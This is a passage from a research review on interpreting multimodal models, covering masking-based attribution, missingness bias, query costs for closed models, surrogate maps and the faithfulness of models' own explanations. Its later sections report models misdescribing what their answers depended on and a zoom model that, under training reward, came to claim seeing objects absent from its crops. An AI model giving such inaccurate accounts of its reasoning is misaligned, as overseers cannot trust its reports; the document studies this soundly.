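DIME's maps were so diffuse that their scores depended on how much of the picture the targets filled. When the position model counted shapes wherever they were, DIME's score rose from 0.27 in sparse grids to 0.41 in dense ones, although its overlap with the objects stayed at about 0.28.

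For the position model, both EMAP and InterSHAP gave lower interaction scores as the questions became harder. On counting questions that gave both colour and shape, EMAP's interaction share fell from 0.821 with one anchor to 0.673 with three, and InterSHAP's fell from 0.921 to 0.629. EMAP also attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to interaction.

Belsare and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the shortcut and that EMAP "hallucinates" synergy. They also conclude that both overall measures are wrong, because more anchors should mean more interaction. The experiment only partly supports these conclusions.

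### Some of the shortcut's interaction is real

Matching the words "red square" to the red squares in a picture already takes both modalities. Consider a model that ignores position and simply counts:

| Picture | "How many red squares?" | "How many blue circles?" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 red squares, 1 blue circle | 3 | 1 |
| 1 red square, 3 blue circles | 1 | 3 |

Every row and column averages 2, so the closest additive model outputs 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 each time and is always wrong. The question doesn't give the number, and the picture doesn't show which shape to count. Belsare and colleagues mostly call this shortcut cross-modal, but in one place they call it unimodal. If it is cross-modal, EMAP should report a large share of interaction.

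The explanation *GridVQA-X* gives for the 60% is also doubtful. It attributes the figure to the damage that masking either modality does to the shortcut, but EMAP pairs every text with every image and doesn't mask anything. The paper's main text describes EMAP as a search for the "minimal adversarial perturbation required to alter a model's classification", which is a different procedure, though the appendix describes it correctly.

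Hessel and Lee had already checked EMAP on artificial data where the answer required interaction between the modalities. Each example had two hidden vectors, one for each modality, and the label depended on whether their dot product was positive. A neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to guessing, when EMAP removed the interactions.

The expectation that interaction should grow with the number of anchors also has a problem, because both methods report interaction as a share, which depends on the separate effects of image and text too. Each extra anchor shrinks the area where a target can be, so the correct count is more often small. In the sparse pictures with three anchors, the most common answer was 1, in 37.2% of cases. The model can then guess better from the question alone, so the share of interaction can fall even if the model does more work to combine image and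 text.

The accuracies of ordinary models fit this account. Three of the four open-weight models in the study did better on these counting questions with three anchors than with one. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 22% to 40%, which is easier to explain if the model was guessing small numbers than if it was reasoning better.

### What the map scores can and can't separate

Each model's detailed scores come from its own set of pictures. In the easier set, all the red squares are targets, so a faithful map of the shortcut model would put all its weight on them and score 1. On the harder pictures, a faithful map of the position model would also score 1 if it highlighted the red squares and the blue circle. MultiSHAP's higher score for the shortcut model may therefore be correct. Measuring only the weight on the blue circle would be a better test, because the shortcut model can ignore the circle.

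Equal averages can also hide differences between types of question. MultiViz averaged 0.44 for both models, but on questions that counted shapes wherever they were, it scored 0.47 for the position model and 0.37 for the shortcut model. On questions with two anchors described by colour and shape, it scored 0.48 for the position model and 0.58 for the shortcut model. The scores varied a lot from picture to picture, so these gaps don't prove that MultiViz distinguished the models, but it would be too strong to call its results for them identical.

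MultiSHAP's maps of the position model are harder to defend. They highlighted every object that matched the target's description, including red squares in the wrong places. Belsare and colleagues prove that those squares have no bearing on the correct answer, and they infer that MultiSHAP can't represent a spatial condition. However, their proof doesn't cover what the model does when parts of the picture are masked. Once the blue circle is masked, "left of the blue circle" has no meaning, and the model may fall back on counting all the red squares. A square in the wrong place would then affect the output for many masked pictures, so MultiSHAP's map would be accurate for those pictures but misleading for the original, where the square has no effect on the answer.

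Results from two small models trained on coloured shapes also can't show how well these methods work on a large model processing photographs. Belsare and colleagues acknowledge that their grids lack the noise of real images and cover only positions and simple attributes.

Still, none of the five methods clearly showed users that one model ignored position. The harder pictures did, because the model's shortcut fails on them. Outsiders can test a closed model the same way. If they suspect that it answers "No" to "Are both dogs white?" whenever it detects anything brown, they can send it a photo of two white dogs on a brown sofa. This tests only the shortcuts that someone thinks of, but it needs no masks and few queries.

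### Masks add something to the picture

Masking methods assume that covering part of an input only removes the information in it. But a black rectangle also adds a large, dark object with sharp edges to an image, and a model can behave differently on masked inputs than on ordinary ones.

*Missingness bias* is distortion in a model's output caused by how researchers represent missing parts of the input. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out pixels pushed image classifiers towards unrelated classes and made it harder for them to use what was still visible. As a result, LIME's explanations were inconsistent and no better than random ones. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives a medical example in which masking unimportant regions of a scan moved predictions towards "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible.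 An explanation based on those predictions could wrongly treat the unimportant regions as evidence of disease.

Words are no easier to remove. Wang and Wang replace them with a special token, which suits models trained with that token, but a chat model may treat it as a strange word. Deleting a word instead can change the question. Without "both", "Are both dogs white?" becomes "Are dogs white?", which is about dogs in general. Without "white", it becomes "Are both dogs?", and the right answer is "Yes". A changed answer would look like evidence that the model relied on the deleted word, even though the model had only answered a different question.

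Researchers also disagree about what should replace the removed parts of an image. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compares 11 simple replacements, including black, random colours, the average colour, several kinds of noise and shuffled pixels. The choice can decide the result of a test. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) ran a deletion test on maps of defects in silicon wafers, first replacing pixels with zeros and then with a blur. ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer, had an advantage with zeros, while Swin-Tiny, another transformer, ranked in the middle. With the blur, they became the two weakest models, and Swin-Tiny's score worsened from 0.440 to 0.700 (lower is better).

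Zeros made sense there because zero is the background value in a wafer map, but a photo of dogs has no such neutral value. The hypothetical example below keeps the white dog visible and measures the interaction between the brown dog and "both". When the brown dog is also visible, the probability of "No" is 0.9 with "both" and 0.6 without it.

| Replacement for the brown dog | "No" with "both" | "No" without "both" | Interaction |
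|---|---|---|---|
| Grey rectangle | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| White dog | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Grass | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The model is the same in all three rows, but the interaction changes size and even sign. When grass replaces one dog, only one dog is left, so the model may answer "No" because "both" no longer makes sense. Each score is correct for its own comparison. The white dog is the best replacement for testing whether the brown colour mattered, and the grass tests whether the presence of a second dog mattered.

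### Better replacements

The neatest remedy is to remove part of the image without putting anything in its place. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) explains that this works for vision transformers because they take a list of tokens, and researchers can leave some out. It doesn't work for convolutional networks, which need a complete grid of pixels. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that leaving tokens out greatly reduced the bias. Users of a closed model can't do this, however, because they can send only complete images and have no control over the tokens.

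Black-box methods that mask parts of an image can use *inpainting*, which fills the masked region with realistic content. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) describes LILI, a version of LIME that fills regions using the inpainting model LaMa instead of painting them in their average colour. LILI can also enlarge the mask beyond the region. This should help when, for example, a dog is masked but a shadow or strip of fur left at the edge would lead LaMa to draw another dog. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) also recommends inpainting, because ordinary masks produce images unlike any natural example.

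*V-SEAM* (2025) measures how far different changes to an image move its representation in LLaVA's encoder. On questions about colour, the representation had a cosine similarity of 0.917 to the original after realistic edits to a chosen detail, compared with 0.689 after a diffusion model redrew the whole picture. Masks and noise also moved it further than the realistic edits. Part of the difference arises because an edit to one detail changes less of the picture. A realistic edit also may not be neutral, because whatever the inpainting model adds is new evidence.

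Specifying which change in the answer counts also helps. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) points out that the usual tests count any change of class, even one that happens only because the picture looks odd. Its own test measures the move towards one plausible alternative. In the dogs example, one could recolour the brown dog white and count only replies of "Yes" as evidence, excluding replies such as "The image appears to be damaged".

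*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* proposes MCal, which corrects the shift in the predicted classes by adjusting the model's output instead of its input. MCal needs class probabilities, which a service that returns only text doesn't supply, but outsiders can still check for a shift. They could take 200 yes-or-no questions with evenly divided answers, mask random parts of the photos and count the replies. If the share of "No" rises from 50% to 70%, masking pushes the model towards "No" regardless of what it covers, and any score for "No" should be interpreted with that bias in mind.

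EMAP avoids masks, but its mismatched image-text pairs can also be odd, such as a photo of a fire hydrant with a question about two dogs. For methods that use masks, the most practical safeguard is to repeat the analysis with a second type of replacement and report both results, since an interaction that appears only with grey rectangles may be an effect of the rectangles.

### What one explanation costs

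Repeating an analysis takes little computing time on an open-weight model. Wang and Wang ran MultiSHAP on a laptop in 70 seconds per input, using 128 random subsets. With a closed model, the user has to pay for a separate request for every masked version of the input.

Wang and Wang estimate that the number of model runs is on the order of subsets × patches × words. With 128 subsets, 49 patches and a ten-word question, that is 128 × 49 × 10 = 62,720 runs for one input. Their pseudocode needs about 47,000, or 20,000 if the program reuses outputs that several pairs share, but the formula still gives a reasonable estimate for planning.

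A 224 by 224 pixel photo counts as 59 tokens (49 patches × 1.2) under OpenAI's rules for GPT-6 Astra. The question and an instruction to answer in one word add about 20, so each request has roughly 80 input tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Sol costs $2 and $10, and GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50. The table assumes the same image token count for all three models. A reply has 5 output tokens without reasoning and 300 with a little reasoning, because OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output.

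| Model | 62,720 queries, no reasoning | 62,720 queries, with reasoning | With reasoning, 20 replies each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.66 | $10 | $198 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $13 | $198 | $3,960 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not available | $793 | $15,860 |

Most of the cost on GPT-6.2 Astra comes from reasoning, and 300 tokens is near the bottom of the range OpenAI gives for its models. A larger photo, at 1024 by 1024 pixels, would count as 1,229 tokens and add about $590 to the middle column for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI halves the price of the three GPT-6 models for batch requests.

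Time is less of an obstacle. The lowest tier that OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra allows 5,000 requests and a million tokens a minute. Within those limits, the 62,720 queries would take about 24 minutes, or about eight hours with 20 replies to each.

One detailed explanation of a leading model costs hundreds of dollars, and a study of 500 inputs, like Wang and Wang's, would cost about $400,000 even with a single reply per query. The 1,280 requests for the dogs example with six parts would cost only about $16 on GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers can therefore afford coarse explanations of leading models, but detailed ones are mostly practical only for models they can run themselves.

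### Noise in repeated replies

Paying for the queries doesn't guarantee a usable result. A share of replies only estimates a probability, and the interaction combines four of these estimates. Their errors don't cancel. If p_k is the true probability for version k and each version gets m replies, the typical error of the interaction is

√( Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k) / m )

For the grey rectangle, the four probabilities were 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and the true interaction was 0.2. The terms p(1 − p) add up to 0.09 + 0.24 + 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.70. With 20 replies to each version, the typical error of the estimate is √(0.70/20), or 0.19, almost as large as the interaction. About one estimate in seven would have the wrong sign, showing a negative interaction instead of synergy.

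To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this interaction from zero at the usual 5% level, researchers would need about 137 replies to each version, or 548 requests for one pair in one context. Detecting an interaction half as large takes four times as many requests. A single patch of the brown dog's ear might have an interaction of only 0.02, and detecting it would take about 55,000 requests, 100 times as many as for the original pair.

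MultiSHAP reduces the noise by averaging each pair over about 32 contexts. If each query gets one reply and the probabilities are similar to those above, the typical error of an entry is √(0.70/32), or 0.15. Reducing this to 0.02 would take about 55 times as many subsets, or 3.4 million queries, and cost about $43,000 on GPT-6.2 Astra. For an average like this, extra money is better spent on new subsets than on more replies to the same ones, because new subsets reduce both the noise in the replies and the error from sampling contexts.

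The noise can also look like a pattern. If the program reuses outputs to save money, it uses the same reply, obtained with only one extra patch visible, to compute that patch's score with every missing word. If that reply is off by chance, the patch can appear to interact with the whole question, and a viewer may mistake the resulting stripe in the matrix for a finding.

Wang and Wang repeated their experiments with three random seeds, so their error bars capture variation in the sampling. Because their models always return the same score for the same input, the error bars don't cover variation between replies.

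The noise is smaller when a model is nearly certain. At a probability of 0.99, p(1 − p) is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 at 0.5. But masking often makes a model less certain, so researchers can't reliably judge from replies to the unmasked photo how many replies the masked versions will need. They can estimate the error by splitting the replies to each version in half and calculating the interaction from each half. If one half gives 0.3 and the other −0.1, they need more replies before they can interpret the sign.

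## Can a closed model be explained by an open one, or by its own account?

A detailed black-box explanation of one answer can take tens of thousands of queries. One can instead draw a heat map of an open-weight model and assume that it also applies to the closed one, or ask the closed model what it relied on. Both methods take hardly any queries, but the resulting explanation is a guess until someone checks it against the closed model's behaviour.

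### Borrowing a map from an open model

Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra and LLaVA both answer "No" to "Are both dogs white?", and a Grad-CAM map of LLaVA highlights the brown dog. The map can explain GPT-6.2 Astra's answer only if it correctly shows what LLaVA relied on, which is already doubtful, and if GPT-6.2 Astra relied on the same parts of the input.

Two models can give the same answer while relying on different features. In the easier pictures of *GridVQA-X*, counting all the red squares gave the same result as counting only those in the right position. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term *decision-basis multiplicity* for cases where models of similar accuracy make the same decision from different features. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) illustrates this with the ten best models for each of 81 datasets. In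 one case, the same feature ranked anywhere from 1st to 11th out of 20 across models with nearly identical accuracy. Some of this variation may come from the explanation method, so different rankings don't prove that the models work differently.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how well open language models can stand in for closed ones. They gave eleven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, more than 3,000 yes-or-no questions about short texts. For each question, they recorded the difference in log probability between the two answers, then deleted the text's sentences one at a time and recorded how that difference changed. Across pairs of one open and one closed model, the median squared correlation (r²) was 0.67 for the log-probability differences and 0.40 for the changes caused by deleting sentences.

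The models seem to agree more on answers than on reasons, but part of the gap comes from pooling all the questions. Two models that usually get the answer right will have similar scores overall, even if their confidence on individual questions differs. Across all pairs of models, the medians were 0.72 for answers and 0.45 for deletions. Among questions with the same correct answer, the gap was small or absent (0.50 for answers and 0.43 for deletions with one correct answer, 0.41 and 0.43 with the other). Even so, the open models typically predicted less than half of the variation in how deletions affected the closed ones. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, the median for deletions across all pairs fell from 0.45 to 0.17.

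Attention maps were the worst guide to which deletions affected a closed model. The open models' average attention weights predicted almost nothing about those effects (0.001), even though they agreed closely with one another (a median of 0.90). Finding the same attention map in several open models is therefore no evidence that it applies to a closed one.

An open model is a better stand-in for a closed one when one piece of evidence dominates. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of questions where a single sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple rule based on word overlap and 29% for chance. On the other questions, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its own answer didn't help identify which of its predictions could be trusted.

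These results concern older models and text alone. The study also left out Claude and GPT-5 because they return no log probabilities. There is very little direct evidence on whether Grad-CAM maps of photos transfer to closed models.

### Training an imitation

Even a small model trained to imitate the closed one may produce the same answers in a different way. Wiegreffe and Pinter's second model similarly matched the first one's predictions with different attention weights.

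Training an imitation on the closed model's replies to masked inputs is more promising, because the imitation then has to reproduce how the answers change when parts of the input are masked. LIME does this with a linear model for a single input. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that most such imitations hold only for one example, and tries to learn one that works across examples. The same queries would then serve many explanations. Rezaee and colleagues applied their text-only imitations to three models, including the closed GPT-4o mini.

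### Checking a borrowed map

Whatever its source, a map can be checked by masking the regions it highlights and sending the photo to the closed model. The same test with regions of equal size elsewhere provides a control. If f_map and f_control are the shares of answers that change, the evidence for the map is

Δ = f_map − f_control

*Look at Where You Think* (2026) made a similar comparison on an open model, Qwen3.5-4B, using regions already marked as evidence. Over 524 questions, accuracy was 37.0% with the evidence masked and 59.2% with an equal area masked elsewhere. Masking elsewhere lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points, so the larger drop came mainly from losing the evidence. The gap between the two conditions was 27.6 points when the evidence covered less than 0.21% of the image and 13.7 points when it covered more than 2.4%.

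Checking 200 answers from a closed model would take 600 requests, with one reply per answer for each of the original photo, the masked photo and the control. A simple rule, such as masking the most central object, would be a useful comparison, since a borrowed map that does no better is of little use. If the map passes, the evidence comes from the closed model's replies, and the open model has only helped to choose what to mask. Showing that the brown dog and the word "both" work together would still take the usual four outputs.

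### Asking for a written reason

A model might answer "No" and explain, "because one dog is brown". The explanation is true of the photo, but the model could have based its answer on the words "Are both" in the question and used the brown dog only to write the explanation.

Parcalabescu and Frank looked for such mismatches in the four open-weight models they had tested with MM-SHAP. Their measure, CC-SHAP, calculates how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets. The score is 1 if the sets are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. When the models chose between true and false captions or judged whether a caption fitted a photo, BakLLaVA and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT had mostly negative scores. The newer mPLUG-Owl3 scored above zero. BakLLaVA and one of the LLaVA-NeXT models also had positive scores when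 they answered questions in their own words.

A low CC-SHAP score doesn't prove that an explanation is false. To write the explanation "one dog is brown", a model has to use the brown dog in the image, whereas the answer "No" also depends heavily on the question. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore describe CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency. Like MM-SHAP, it needs the model's probabilities.

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, designed a test that needs only a model's answers, and ran it on eight open-weight models and two closed ones, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, a model received a film's plot summary and poster, named the film's genres, and said which genres it would have named from each input alone. They then gave it each input alone and compared its answers with what it had said. The table pools the results from all ten models.

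| Input that gives the same genres by itself | According to the models | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 48.8% | 25.5% |
| Poster only | 8.3% | 16.9% |
| Either one | 28.6% | 19.6% |
| Neither | 14.3% | 38.0% |

The models needed both inputs far more often than their own accounts implied. An additive model can also need both inputs to reach its answer, so this does not by itself show that the accounts understated interaction.

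The models were no better at predicting the effect of an input they had not yet received. Given only the summary or only the poster, they typically predicted that the other would change their answer in 9.6% of cases. Their answer changed in 70.1%, or 62.9% when Javadov and colleagues ignored small differences between lists of genres. Across four tasks, answers changed more often than the models predicted in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. In the other two, no answers changed.

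The wording of the request explains part of the gap. The original prompt included a hint that repeating the current answer was expected if the missing input would add nothing. Removing it for two of the open models raised the typical prediction in the film task from 10.3% to 32.0%.

The models' accounts still contained useful information. In the film task, when a model stated that its input was insufficient, restoring the missing input changed the answer in a median of 77.6% of cases. But the models gave this warning in only 13.9% of the cases where the answer changed. On 55 questions about driving scenes split between two groups of cameras, when a model named one group as sufficient, that group contained the marked evidence 97.3% of the time. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also reports that language models' explanations help predict their behaviour. An explanation can evidently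 identify the right evidence but misdescribe how the answer depends on it.

Both closed models ran without reasoning, so these results may not apply to the way people usually use the leading models.

### Asking for a box

A box that a model draws around its evidence is easier to test than a written explanation, because one can mask exactly the area inside it. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, trained small open models to cite boxes in video frames as they reasoned. They blacked out the cited boxes, then same-sized boxes elsewhere in the same frames, and counted how many correct answers became wrong.

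In artificial videos of colliding objects, masking the cited boxes changed 9.7% of correct answers, compared with 4.5% for the control. In real videos, the figures were 2.3% and 2.1%, so the answers hardly depended on those particular boxes. The boxes matched the named objects in both kinds of video, so checking their position would not have revealed this problem.

Redundancy explains some of the difference. In the real videos, a cited object was typically visible in 14 of the 16 frames, but the model cited it in only two. Blacking out the object in every frame changed 10.2% of correct answers, compared with 5.5% for the control, so the object mattered even though no single view of it was essential. The test needs only inputs and outputs, so it would also work on a closed model that can draw boxes, but Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy did not try this.

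*SciEGQA* (2025) tests the regions that a model marks in a scientific document by cutting them out and giving them to Qwen3.5-27B, which then answers the question. A correct answer shows that the regions contain enough information for Qwen, but the model that marked them may have relied on something else.

### Reading the crop log

Some models zoom in while they reason, by requesting part of the image and receiving an enlarged crop. A log of these crops shows which parts the model requested and in what order, but the answer may not have depended on them.

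Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, replaced the image crops made by two open models, DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, with crops of the wrong place. Accuracy on V\*, a test about small details in large photos, fell by 1.05 and 1.64 points, and neither drop was statistically significant. Inserting mistakes into the models' written reasoning lowered accuracy by 13.09 and 8.20 points. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a written mistake can give the wrong colour, while a wrong crop may just lack the object.

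Other models react very differently. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, replaced every crop with a random one of the same shape in six open models. These are the results on V\*:

| Model | Accuracy without zooming | With its own crops | With random crops | Runs with random crops that reached the zoom limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
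| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

The last three models clearly responded to what the crops contained. They often detected that a crop didn't match their request and kept zooming until they reached the limit. Forcing them to answer at that point recovered only part of the loss. But these large falls overstate how much the models normally gain from zooming, which was at most 6.9 points on this test, because random crops mislead a model as well as depriving it of the right ones.

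Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of single crops in three of the models. Let g be the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. The effect of a crop's content is then

g(after the real crop) − g(after a random crop)

For DeepEyes, g rose by an average of 0.41 after a real crop and 0.36 after a random one, so most of the rise did not depend on what the crop showed. The effect was below 0.01 in size for 81% of DeepEyes's crops, 56% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 29% of Mini-o3's. Qwen3-VL-8B often gave the answer a probability close to 1 before it zoomed, so a crop could add little.

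A model's description of a crop can also be wrong. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, replaced each model's first crop with one that did or did not show the object in question. DeepEyes described the object as visible in 98.8% of the crops that lacked it. CodeV, a model trained to zoom into the right place, described the object as not visible in 87.9% of the crops that showed it.

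When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, its accuracy on V\* without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, but the rate at which it falsely reported seeing the object also rose, from 51.7% to 100%. They suspect that many training questions didn't require zooming, so the model could ignore the crops and still earn its reward. They trained a new model, first on 1,000 worked examples of how to use crops and then on questions that it answered better with the right crop. In 94.5% of crops, this model correctly judged whether the object was present. Choosing better questions wasn't enough on its own, because without the worked examples the model reported the object in 96.3% of the crops that lacked it.

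Even when a crop changes the answer, the reason may be unclear. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) distinguishes several possibilities: a crop can supply pixels the model lost when it shrank the photo, remove a distracting background, or make the model use information it already had. If a crop of the brown dog leads to the answer "No", the log doesn't show which of these happened, or how the model combined the crop with the word "both".

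All of these crop experiments used open models. Wang and colleagues could not extend theirs to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini because outsiders can't replace the crops those models receive or read their token probabilities. They note that replacing crops would work on a closed model if outsiders could control what the zoom tool returns. A developer who supplies their own zoom tool could return random crops and compare the answers, although the results might not apply to the model's built-in zoom. Masking the requested region in the original photo is simpler, but it also hides the region from the model's first view, so it can show that the answer depended on those pixels but not that it depended on the crop.
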